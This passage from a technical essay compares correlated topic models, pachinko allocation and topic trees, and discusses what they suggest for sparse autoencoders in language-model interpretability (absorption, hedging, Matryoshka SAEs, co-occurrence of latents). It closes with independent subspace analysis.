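### Topic graphs

The CTM also lets researchers map how topics relate. A map with a line between every pair of correlated topics would be too crowded, because some topics are correlated only through a third. Suppose the scores for genetics and vaccination each have a correlation of 0.6 with the score for disease, and are related to each other only through disease. Their correlation is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Once we know a document's disease score, however, its genetics score doesn't further help us predict its vaccination score.

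The inverse of the covariance matrix makes this distinction. For Gaussian variables, an entry of the inverse is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. In the example, the entry for genetics and vaccination is zero, so the graph has no line between them.

Estimated entries are almost never exactly zero, so Blei and Lafferty use the lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, to predict each topic's score from the other topics' scores. The penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero. In the strict version of the graph, a line connects two topics if each has a non-zero coefficient in the regression for the other. Increasing the penalty removes lines from the graph.

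The graph for 16,351 articles published in *Science* between 1990 and 1999 grouped topics into recognisable areas such as neuroscience and genetics. The regressions treat each document's estimated scores as if they were observed, so errors in the scores can add or remove lines. The graph also depends on how the fitting procedure resolves the ambiguity in Σ. It is useful for browsing a collection, but a missing line is weak evidence that two subjects are unrelated.

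### Better predictions and more topics

Blei and Lafferty compared the two priors on the 1,452 articles that *Science* published in 1960, using a vocabulary of 5,612 words. They used ten-fold cross-validation to measure the probability each model assigned to articles it had not been fitted to. LDA did best with about 30 topics and the CTM with about 90. The CTM did better than LDA at every number of topics they tried.

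This result fits Li and McCallum's argument about specific topics. Dividing a broad subject into several related topics creates topics that often occur together, a pattern that the logistic normal can capture but the Dirichlet can't. The result shows that the additional topics helped to predict new articles, but not that the collection really has 90 topics or that the CTM's topics are the right ones.

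A second test measured how well each model, with 50 topics, predicted the rest of an article from some of its words. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. The CTM's advantage was largest when only a few words were given, which is when a prior should matter most. Its perplexity was then nearly 200 words lower than LDA's, a difference of about 10%. The CTM could infer a topic from a related one that had already appeared, while LDA could not predict words from a topic until that topic itself had appeared.

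The CTM needs more parameters to gain this flexibility. A covariance matrix for 90 topics has 4,095 separate entries, and there were only 1,452 articles to estimate them from. Li and McCallum found that this can be a serious problem. They fitted several 160-topic models to different fractions of a collection of machine-learning abstracts, and the CTM did noticeably worse than LDA when training data were scarce. A covariance matrix for 160 topics has 12,880 separate entries, and even the full training set had only about 1,235 abstracts.

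### Can people find the intruding word?

Good predictions do not guarantee readable topics. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this with LDA, the CTM and probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), an older model that estimates each document's topic proportions separately instead of drawing them from a shared distribution. They fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

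In the word-intrusion task, eight paid online workers judged each set of six words, shown in random order. Five were the most probable words in one topic. The sixth, the intruder, had a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another. The intruder is obvious in a coherent topic, as "apple" is among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow", but people have to guess if the topic's own words have little in common. A topic's score, called model precision, is the fraction of people who pick the intruder. Random guessing would give about 0.17.

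One LDA topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

Chang and colleagues also measured prediction on unseen articles. They ranked the whole vocabulary by predicted probability and averaged the ranks of the words that actually appeared, so lower numbers are better:

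| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | 784 | 789 | 796 |
| New York Times | 100 | 778 | 762 | 785 |
| New York Times | 150 | 777 | 756 | 770 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | 962 | 937 | 976 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | 936 | 880 | 952 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | 930 | 852 | 945 |

The CTM ranked the words best in five of the six settings. It had the best average log likelihood in three settings, LDA in two and pLSI in one. Yet people were worst at finding intruders in the CTM's topics and, in most settings, best at finding them in LDA's. Across the models, higher likelihood was associated with lower precision.

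#### A problem with the topics or the test?

Chang and colleagues suggest that correlations between topics may have distorted the test's results. The intruder is a word from another topic, and it may seem to belong if the two topics are closely related. For instance, "vaccine" would be hard to spot among words about genes, even if both topics were coherent.

This could explain part of the result, but perhaps not much of it. Suppose a model has 100 topics, each closely related to five others. If intruders are equally likely to come from any other topic, only about 5% come from a closely related one. Even if everyone missed all of those, average precision would fall by only about five percentage points. Both models faced the same test, so the explanation also requires the CTM's topics to be more closely related than LDA's. That is plausible if LDA merges related subjects, but Chang and colleagues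 did not report whether people made more mistakes when the intruder came from a correlated topic.

The CTM also did worst on a second task, in which people read the title and opening of an article and saw four topics. Three were the topics with the highest estimated proportions in the article, and people had to pick out the fourth, an intruder to which the model assigned a low probability. The scoring may have favoured the other models, however, so this result may not confirm that the CTM was at fault. When someone chose the wrong topic, the penalty was the logarithm of the ratio of that topic's estimated proportion to the intruder's. The LDA models had α = 1 for every topic, so in a 120-word article with 50 topics, no proportion could fall below 1/170. Chang and colleagues smoothed pLSI in a similar way. The CTM has no such minimum, so its penalty for the same mistake could be far larger.

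Than and Ho measured topic quality without intruders, using the automatic coherence score of Mimno and colleagues, which is higher when a topic's top words often appear in the same documents. Coherence fell as the number of topics grew, and it fell faster with the original CTM algorithm than with their own. Chang and colleagues had used the original algorithm, so at least some of the CTM's poor performance in their study may reflect how the model was fitted rather than its prior. But Than and Ho did not include LDA in this comparison, and the score can be higher when topics are merged, as it was for the topic that combined "cortex" and "fmri".

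The study therefore doesn't show that modelling correlations makes topics worse. Whatever the cause, it still shows more generally that a model can predict better while people understand its topics less well. Repeating the word-intrusion task with intruders drawn only from unrelated topics would test the proposed explanation more directly.

### Groups of topics

A covariance matrix describes topics two at a time, which can miss how larger groups behave. Consider three topics, health, insurance and drugs, that each appear in half of the documents. In one collection they appear independently. In another, each document covers either one of them or all three:

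| Topics present | Independent | One or all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Exactly two | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In both collections, any two of the topics appear together in a quarter of the documents, as they would if they were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, even though the topics in the second collection are dependent. A Gaussian's only parameters are its means and covariances, so the CTM cannot directly represent the difference.

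Li and McCallum's pachinko allocation model (PAM) can represent such groups. In the version they tested, a root connects to a set of super-topics, each super-topic connects to ordinary topics, and each ordinary topic connects to words. For each document, PAM draws one set of proportions over the super-topics and, for each super-topic, another over its topics. To generate each word, it uses these proportions to pick a super-topic and then a topic, and draws the word from that topic.

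In the second collection above, one super-topic could cover all three topics and three others could cover one topic each. A topic can also belong to several groups. In Li and McCallum's example, health appears with cooking under one super-topic and with insurance and drugs under another. PAM can therefore represent articles about healthy recipes and articles about medical costs without implying that recipes and insurance tend to occur together.

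PAM represents correlations with an additional layer rather than a more complicated prior. All its distributions are Dirichlets, so Gibbs sampling still works. But the sampler has to evaluate every path for every word, and with 50 super-topics and 100 topics there are 5,000 paths. There are also 5,000 Dirichlet parameters linking super-topics to topics, almost as many as the 5,050 distinct entries in a 100-topic covariance matrix. PAM saves parameters only if it needs few super-topics or if each one connects to only a few topics.

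On the machine-learning abstracts, LDA predicted best with 40 topics, the CTM with 60 and PAM with 160. PAM's best result was only slightly better than the CTM's, and the CTM did better than PAM when there were few topics.

Li and McCallum also asked five people to compare 25 pairs of similar topics from PAM and LDA and choose the more coherent and specific topic in each pair. According to their results table, most judges preferred PAM's topic in 16 pairs and LDA's in 9 (the text gives 19 for PAM, but 19 and 9 don't add up to 25). A 16 to 9 split could easily arise by chance, so this is weak evidence that PAM's topics are better. But it doesn't suggest that modelling correlations has to make topics less readable.

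### Trees of topics

Covariance is also symmetric, so it cannot show which of two topics is the parent and which is the child. Topic trees represent this relationship directly.

In hierarchical LDA, topics form a tree, with general vocabulary at the top and more specific subjects further down. Each document follows a single path from the root to a leaf and draws all its words from the topics along that path. A document that uses the robotics topic, for example, also has the topics above it, such as artificial intelligence and computer science. *The nested Chinese restaurant process and Bayesian nonparametric inference of topic hierarchies* (2007) describes the prior on these paths. At each fork, a document usually takes an existing branch, and is more likely to take one that many other documents have taken, but it can also start a new one. The data therefore help determine how many branches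 the tree has.

Li and McCallum point out that a document in hierarchical LDA cannot cover both robotics and natural language processing, even though both belong under artificial intelligence, because each document is limited to one path through the topic hierarchy. Their PAM allows such combinations by choosing a new path for each word, but its super-topics have no vocabulary of their own. *Mixtures of Hierarchical Topics with Pachinko Allocation* combines the two approaches by giving higher-level topics their own words and letting a document use several branches, which improved predictions on unseen documents.

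These models capture more than a covariance matrix can, but the modeler has to choose how many levels and super-topics to use and how to connect them. Li, Blei and McCallum (2012) acknowledge in *Nonparametric Bayes Pachinko Allocation* that PAM's flexibility makes it harder to determine the right structure, and they propose a version that infers the structure from the data.

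## Would modelling correlations improve sparse autoencoders?

SAEs start from much the same prior as LDA. The CTM replaced LDA's prior with one that learns which topics occur together, and a similar change looks promising for SAEs. It would remove the incentive for absorption but do little about hedging, and the CTM's own prior is a poor fit for latents. Researchers have mostly taken other approaches. Some build a hierarchy into the SAE, while others leave the SAE unchanged and model afterwards how its latents occur together.

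### The CTM's prior applied to latents

The CTM turns correlated Gaussian scores into proportions with the softmax. Latent strengths don't have to sum to 1, so we can keep the exponentials and drop the division. Each strength is then fᵢ = exp(ηᵢ), where the scores η come from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. This is a correlated log-normal prior. Using it in place of the exponential prior changes the SAE's loss to

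‖x − x̂‖² + 2σ²[½(η − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(η − μ) + η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₘ], where ηᵢ = log fᵢ.

The correlations enter through the quadratic term. Suppose the scores of two latents have mean 0 and variance 1. The quadratic term then has these values:

| Scores of the two latents | Independent | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both high (1.5 and 1.5) | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| One high, one low (1.5 and −1.5) | 2.25 | 11.25 |

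The correlated prior penalises two related latents less when they are strong together and much more when only one is strong. The L1 penalty does not distinguish between these cases.

The first obstacle is that latents are usually off. As a strength approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the quadratic term goes to infinity, so the prior gives no probability to an exact zero, and every latent would be active on every token. For a single latent whose score has mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable strength is exp(−1), or 0.37. Treating tiny strengths as zero doesn't fix this, because a latent that is near 0 on 99% of tokens and near 1 on the rest has scores in two clusters, which a single Gaussian fits badly.

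The other obstacle is the size of Σ. A covariance matrix for 100 topics has 5,050 distinct entries, while one for 16,384 latents has about 134 million. An SAE of that width for Gemma 2 2B has about 75 million encoder and decoder weights. A GPU can store this matrix, but estimating it is harder. If two unrelated latents are each active on 1 in 10,000 tokens, they will both be active on only about five tokens in 500 million, which is too few to distinguish a weak positive correlation from a weak negative one. The latents also change during training, so the estimates would keep going out of date.

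### Cheaper priors

We can allow exact zeros by modelling separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is. The synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench* already work this way, with correlated Gaussian variables behind the on-off features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also keep the covariance matrix small by writing it as

Σ = FFᵀ + a diagonal matrix,

where F has one row for each of the 16,384 features but only 25 columns. That takes about 410,000 numbers instead of 134 million. Each column acts as a shared influence, such as whether the text is computer code, that makes many features more or less likely at once.

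A low-rank matrix like this can represent broad themes, but not thousands of separate parent-child pairs, since each pair would need its own column. *SynthSAEBench* adds its hierarchies separately, as trees. A sparse inverse covariance matrix, like the one behind the CTM's topic graphs, would suit specific pairs better. With 20 links per latent, it would have about 164,000 off-diagonal entries, but training would have to find the right ones among 134 million candidates.

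Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use their model to generate data, which is much easier than fitting it. Under a correlated on-off prior, the penalty for turning on one latent depends on which others are on. Finding the most probable set of active latents therefore requires searching over combinations, which an SAE's single-pass encoder cannot do.

Another option is to train the encoder to output a distribution for each latent and then sample from it, as variational autoencoders do. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with an independent Gaussian prior on each latent. With each latent's variance fixed and no sampling, the prior only added a penalty on the latents' squared strengths. With sampling, the share of variance the SAE explained fell from 90% to 33%, and removing the prior's term from the loss raised it only to 35%.

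Most of the damage came from the noise changing which latents the Top-k step kept. In an ordinary Top-k SAE, the weakest latent kept was typically only 0.0001 stronger than the strongest one dropped. In the sampled version, two passes over the same token kept sets of latents that overlapped little more than chance would predict. Baker and Li used a one-layer language model and kept 256 of 2,048 latents, so a sparser SAE might be less affected. Their result is still a warning for richer priors, because sampling caused problems even without correlations to estimate.

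As of early December 2026, there was no known SAE trained with a learned covariance matrix. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) deals with anticorrelated features by changing the activation function instead. *Priors in Time* (2025) points out that SAE training also treats latents as independent from one token to the next, although activations depend heavily on context. A covariance matrix for single tokens would not remove this assumption.

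#### What a correlated prior could fix

Even a prior that fitted perfectly would not choose the right latents in the earlier parent and child example, where the parent is on alone for 30% of tokens and with the child for 10%. With two latents, the correct and absorbed solutions both reconstruct perfectly, so the prior has to decide. If we ignore strengths and consider only which latents are active, the average penalty (the negative log probability of the pattern) is:

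| Prior | Correct solution | Absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latents | 0.998 | 0.936 |
| Correlated latents | 0.898 | 0.898 |

The independent prior favours absorption, as the L1 penalty does. The correlated prior fits the correct and absorbed solutions equally well. In the correct solution it learns that the second latent is active only with the first, and in the absorbed solution it learns that the two are never active together. Varying strengths could favour the correct solution, because a single latent cannot represent the strengths of both parent and child when they vary separately.

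This approach is less suited to hedging. If the child has no latent, there is no correlation between latents to model. We could instead let the average noise depend on the parent's latent, but the data would then determine only the sum of the latent's direction and the average noise that accompanies it, so the parent's own direction would remain unknown.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Topic trees separate general topics from specific ones, which a covariance matrix cannot do. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did something similar for latents by putting them in order. The first group of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

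loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²,

where x̂ⱼ uses only the latents in the first j groups. In their main experiment, the five reconstructions used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

The parent and child example shows what this does. Suppose that the first group contains only one latent. Its error when it works alone depends on what it represents:

| First latent | Average error alone |
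|---|---|
| Parent, but silent when the child is present (absorbed) | 0.200 |
| Parent (correct) | 0.100 |
| Parent plus 0.30 of the child (hedged) | 0.070 |

The nested loss penalises absorption, because if the parent latent for "animal" doesn't fire on a dog, the first group has no other way to represent that the dog is an animal. But hedging also gets a lower loss than the correct solution, because the first group is effectively a very narrow SAE.

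#### The measured trade-off

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which use the same activation function without the nested loss, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These results are for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
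| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training a Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer than training an ordinary one. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to words for girls and women, including names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents learned one for "Lily" and kept the general latent intact.

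Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on targeted probe perturbation and on a related test that removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. Those gains are weak evidence, because Chanin later found that when these tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at every sparsity level, which is stronger evidence.

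Two studies that tested SAEs on known features disagree about Matryoshka SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, they recovered features better than four other types, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88 for detecting individual features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran four types on the same synthetic data and found that Matryoshka recovered features worst. With 20 latents active, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for Top-k. With 100 active, the scores were 0.38 and 0.83. The two studies measured recovery differently and may have trained the SAEs differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents never fire when few are allowed to be active, which might explain the gap at 20 active latents but is unlikely to explain the gap at 100.

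The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more comes mainly from toy models. The evidence for language models is indirect and relies on Chanin and colleagues' finding that narrow SAEs hedge more.

#### Rebalancing the levels

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each reconstruction in the Matryoshka loss its own weight β, so that the two errors could cancel out. They tested this on a parent feature that was on for 25% of inputs and three children, each on for 15% of the parent's occurrences. The inner reconstruction used only the first latent:

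| Weight on the inner reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | Absorption |
| 0.25 | Almost perfect recovery |
| Very large | Hedging |

However, no single weight works for every child. When the three children were active in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still hedged slightly with the most common child, and the rarest child's latent still showed slight absorption.

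The SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B had five levels. The outermost reconstruction had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was a fixed fraction of the weight of the level outside it. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, the SAEs did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation and a measure of feature splitting. Absorption also stayed low.

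The choice of 0.75 is tentative. When Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants with three training runs each, only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish them, and four of those measured reconstruction. On standard sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best in each set of runs. Chanin and colleagues used ten runs for each fraction, which helps, but some of their tests are among the noisiest. The toy results support rebalancing more strongly than the language-model results support any particular value.

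#### Children that require a parent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and activates a single child latent. In effect, the prior gives zero probability to a child being active without its parent. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, one top-level latent responded to marriage in general, and its children responded to divorce, engagement and weddings.

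Muchane and colleagues report better reconstruction than a standard SAE, with latents that were at least as interpretable. But the structure is restrictive in the same way as hierarchical LDA's. Each child latent has one parent, and two children of the same parent cannot be active together. Health, which goes with both cooking and insurance in Li and McCallum's example, would need two latents. Muchane and colleagues also add a loss term for how well the top level alone reconstructs the activation. This could cause some hedging, though they gave the term a weight of only 0.1.

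### Modelling the latents after training

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary SAE and then study which latents occur together. In a co-occurrence graph, each latent is a point, and a line joins two latents that are active together much more often than chance would predict. Researchers usually measure this by dividing the share of tokens on which both latents are active by the product of their separate shares. If two latents are each active on 1% of tokens, and both are active on 0.5%, the ratio is 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 50.

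Building such a graph takes little compute, because only pairs that occur together need counting. A token with 80 active latents adds 3,160 pairs. As with correlated topics, two latents may be linked only because each is linked to a third. Blei and Lafferty's lasso method could remove such links, but it would require 16,384 regressions.

A co-occurrence graph describes latents, which may not match the features. In the parent and child example, the correct latents are active together on 10% of tokens, 2.5 times as often as expected by chance. The absorbed latents are never active together, so the graph would show "animal" and "dog" as mutually exclusive. Modelling correlations after training therefore carries over the errors that correlations caused during training.

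#### Topics made of latents

In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) group latents with topic models. Their Mechanistic Topic Models treat a document as a collection of latents rather than words. For each latent, they count the tokens in the document on which its strength is above the 80th percentile of its non-zero strengths. After discarding latents that seem spurious or unrelated to topics, such as those for grammar, they fit LDA or one of two newer topic models to the counts.

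When LDA is run on latents instead of words, a topic is a group of latents that tend to occur in the same documents, and each latent has a written description. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, LDA on words found a religious topic and some broad poetic themes. LDA on latents also found a religious topic, along with one on history and civic life and one on race and cultural identity.

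Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a document and the topics two models assigned to it, and asked which set described it better. They used eight collections and presented topics either as lists or as summaries. A model based on latents ranked first in 14 of the 16 combinations of collection and format, and the latent version of a model beat its word version in 42 of 48 comparisons. The advantage was largest for Reddit comments, poems and stories, where it averaged 195 rating points, equivalent to winning about 75% of direct comparisons. Human rankings from a 68-person study on two of the collections broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's.

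These models represent correlations between latents by assigning correlated latents to a shared topic, much as PAM represents correlations between topics with super-topics. They don't model correlations between topics. One version draws topic proportions from a logistic normal, as the CTM does, but fixes the covariance matrix to the identity. Learning that matrix would be a realistic use of the CTM's fix, because the matrix for 100 topics would be small and the proportions of topics in a document don't need exact zeros. It would help researchers describe documents but would not correct the latents.

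### Networks that arrange features by co-occurrence

All these methods search for feature directions that they treat as given. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that a network's feature directions may depend on which features occur together.

They trained small autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Each word is a known feature, and the network must compress all of them into a few hundred dimensions. If word i has direction wᵢ and is present when fᵢ = 1, the network's estimate of it is

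ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is the interference from other words. In the usual account of superposition, it is only noise, which the ReLU and a negative offset bᵢ filter out.

Correlated words change this, because interference from related words is evidence that a word is present. Suppose that "Beatles" has a squared length of 0.4 and an offset of −0.4, and that three related words each overlap with it by 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative:

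| Words present | Estimate for "Beatles" |
|---|---|
| "Beatles" alone | 0 |
| "Beatles" and the three related words | 0.6 |
| Two related words without "Beatles" | 0 |

The trained network behaved similarly. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle in calendar order, as they do in real language models, because neighbouring months are mentioned together more often. The months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled out when all twelve were present.

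A network also needs smaller weights when features share directions. Filtering needs a direction of roughly length 1 for each feature, so the total squared length of the weights is about the number of features. If the data vary mainly in a few shared ways, a network can reconstruct them with a total squared length close to its number of dimensions. Accordingly, Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

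#### Why voices in a room are different

In x = As, this means that the mixing matrix A depends on the correlations among the sources s. Classical source separation did not have this problem. The mixing matrix for a recording depends on where the people and microphones are, so it stays the same even if two people often talk at the same time.

A mixing matrix of this kind would cause no extra difficulty for classical ICA, because whitening removes the effect of any invertible A. It matters when there are more features than dimensions. Sparse recovery is most reliable when features that are active together have nearly perpendicular directions, but in the networks these features lie close together.

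It also casts doubt on some measures of SAE quality. Bussmann and colleagues treat low similarity between decoder columns as a sign that latents do not combine several features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the L0 that gives the lowest average similarity. If related features have similar directions, the SAE with the least similar latents may not be the most accurate. Also, if the direction for a word such as "Beatles" is short, its latent will be weak, and a sparsity penalty may remove it.

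The study does not establish how much of this happens in language models. Its autoencoder encodes and decodes with the same weights and has no task other than reconstruction. Structure can also come from the computation a network performs. Networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face arrange them in a circle even when all pairs of numbers are equally common, because the calculation uses sines and cosines. A circle of features therefore does not by itself show that correlations produced it.

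### Does a better fit make latents easier to read?

The CTM predicted unseen text better than LDA, but people found its topics harder to read. There is little sign that a better fit makes SAE latents more readable either. Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs, but a language model was about equally good at predicting when the latents of each would fire. With stronger correlations in *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents detected individual features slightly less well. The hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues is the main case where both reconstruction and readability reportedly improved.

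Zheng and colleagues repeated the word-intrusion test with GPT-4.1 in place of people. For topics made of latents, it saw the latents' descriptions instead of words. It also rated how closely the top items in each topic were related, on a scale from 1 to 3. These are some of the results for LDA:

| Collection | Intruders found, words | Intruders found, latents | Rating, words | Rating, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
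| Newsgroup posts | 75% | 83% | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Congressional bills | 71% | 81% | 2.96 | 2.88 |
| Reddit comments | 56% | 80% | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Poems | 55% | 73% | 2.30 | 2.61 |

GPT-4.1 found intruders more often with latents in all eight collections, but rated the latent topics higher in only four. A written description gives more information than a single word, which may make intruders easier to spot. Zheng and colleagues had also removed unclear latents beforehand. The test therefore supports latents as building blocks for topics, but doesn't show whether an individual latent represents one feature.

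An intruder test for a single latent would use several passages that activate the latent strongly and one that does not. A latent with errors caused by correlations can still pass. For example, the S latent that does not activate on "short" would pass easily, and so would a hedged "animal" latent. A more demanding test would choose passages across the latent's full range of activation strengths and take intruders from closely related features. To reveal absorption, it should also include passages where the labelled feature is present but the latent is inactive.

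## What can be recovered when sources depend on each other in groups?

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) keeps the linear equation of ICA but lets sources depend on each other within groups, as long as the groups are independent. With unlimited data, ISA can recover each group's subspace (the line, plane or larger flat space that its directions span), but not the individual sources inside it.

### From lines to planes

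Electrodes on a pregnant woman's skin pick up electrical signals from both her heart and the fetus's. Lahat notes in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis* (2012) that a common model treats a heart as an electric dipole that rotates in space, so describing it takes more than one number at each moment. Ordinary ICA would have to split each heart's signal into several sources and treat them as independent.

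In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) proposed treating each group of dependent sources as a single component with several dimensions, and illustrated the idea on heart recordings. Ordinary ICA identifies one line for each source, and Cardoso generalised these lines to subspaces. Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer developed a version for images in 2000, called independent subspaces.

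If S₁ lists the strengths of the sources in the first group and the columns of A₁ are their directions, the model is

x = A₁S₁ + A₂S₂ + … + A_M S_M, with p(S₁, …, S_M) = p₁(S₁) × … × p_M(S_M).

The model places no restriction on the joint distribution of sources within a group, so they may be correlated or never active together. As in classical ICA, the model assumes that the full mixing matrix is square and invertible and that there is no noise.

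### Why the axes stay unknown

Suppose one group is the opening section's example of a point moving round a circle, with strengths s₁ = cos φ and s₂ = sin φ. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, the new strengths are cos(φ − θ) and sin(φ − θ). They describe the same circle and are just as independent of the other groups. Every pair of perpendicular axes therefore fits the data equally well, and more data would not help us choose. The data do determine the plane of the circle and the group's contribution to each observation, s₁a₁ + s₂a₂.

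Any invertible transformation inside a group, including stretching and shearing, leaves the groups independent of each other, so independence between groups cannot determine the axes within a group. This is true even if the group's points don't form a symmetric shape such as a circle. If they formed the letter A, we might prefer axes that keep the letter upright, but that would be our convention. Whitening removes the stretching and shearing, so only rotations and reflections remain ambiguous.

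Whitening makes ordinary ICA recover the wrong directions for correlated sources, but in independent subspace analysis (ISA) it changes only the axes within each group. If "animal" and "dog" form a group that is independent of everything else, whitening preserves the plane containing their two directions, however strongly they are correlated. But ISA cannot identify which directions in that plane belong to "animal" and "dog".

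### When the groups are unique

The grouping would also be ambiguous without a further rule. Four independent sources fit a model with groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, one with groups {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and one with all four in a single group. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis therefore requires each group to be irreducible, meaning that no change of axes would split it into independent parts.

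With that requirement, any data with finite covariance have exactly one decomposition, up to the order of the groups and invertible transformations inside each. Independent Gaussian sources are an exception, as in ordinary ICA, because the data determine only the subspace those sources occupy together. Theis sketched a proof, as did Gutch and Theis (2007) in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility*. Gutch and Theis (2012) later gave the general result for data with finite covariance in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*.

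The theorem applies to any data because it allows a trivial answer, a single group containing everything. If every feature in a network depends at least slightly on some other, and these links connect all the features, the whole activation space may be one irreducible group. Researchers could still look for groups that are as independent as possible, but Theis warns that such a decomposition is no longer unique and depends on the objective and the algorithm.

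The ambiguity within groups also remains in more general models. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) allows nonlinear mixing by using an extra observed variable, such as a class label, that changes the distribution of the sources. Its method still recovers irreducible groups only up to an invertible transformation of each subspace.

### Measuring a group by its length

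To fit the model, Hyvärinen and Hoyer assumed that the density of a group depends only on the length of its vector. On whitened data, with outputs yᵢ = wᵢᵀz, the length of the projection onto group j's subspace is

rⱼ = √(sum of yᵢ² over the outputs i in group j).

Rotating the axes inside the subspace leaves rⱼ unchanged, as it should if those axes are arbitrary. The algorithm chooses the directions that maximise the average of

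G(r₁²) + G(r₂²) + … + G(r_M²),

where G is the logarithm of the assumed density. One choice from their work is G(u) = −α√u plus a constant, which amounts to minimising the average total length r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M. If every group has one dimension, each length is just |yᵢ| and the total is the familiar L1 penalty.

Whitening fixes the average of each rⱼ², so a subspace has a low average length if it is inactive most of the time and strongly active now and then. Suppose that two independent sources each move in their own plane, at a random angle and with constant strength while active. We can compare the true planes with two wrong ones that each combine one coordinate from each source:

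| Activity of each source | Average total length, true planes | Average total length, wrong planes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Always | 2.83 | 2.71 |

The objective is lower for the true planes if the sources are usually off, but higher if they never switch off, because the assumed density is then wrong. That case would need a different G. The same kind of mismatch made InfoMax fail on independent sources in the brain imaging simulations.

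#### Complex cells

Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied ISA to small patches of natural photographs. The directions in each subspace were patterns of light and dark stripes with similar positions, orientations and widths. They differed mainly in phase, which is where the stripes fall within the pattern.

Two such patterns that are a quarter of a cycle apart respond to a sliding set of stripes with cos φ and sin φ. As the stripes move, this pair of responses traces a circle in the plane, and its length √(cos²φ + sin²φ) stays at 1. Complex cells in the visual cortex similarly respond to an edge of a particular orientation anywhere in a small region, while simple cells respond only if the edge is in the right place.

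The resemblance is partly built in, because neuroscientists already modelled complex cells by summing the squares of several filters' outputs, but the photographs determined which filters belonged together. The result is still a good example of a group whose length and angle are both meaningful, since the length is the pattern's strength and the angle is its exact position.

### Ordinary ICA followed by grouping

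Cardoso also asked what ordinary ICA does with data of this kind. It often finds outputs that each lie within a single group, so a researcher only has to work out which outputs belong together.

Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, explain the shortcut by splitting the objective in two. The mutual information between groups, which ISA minimises, equals

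(mutual information among all outputs) − (total mutual information inside the groups).

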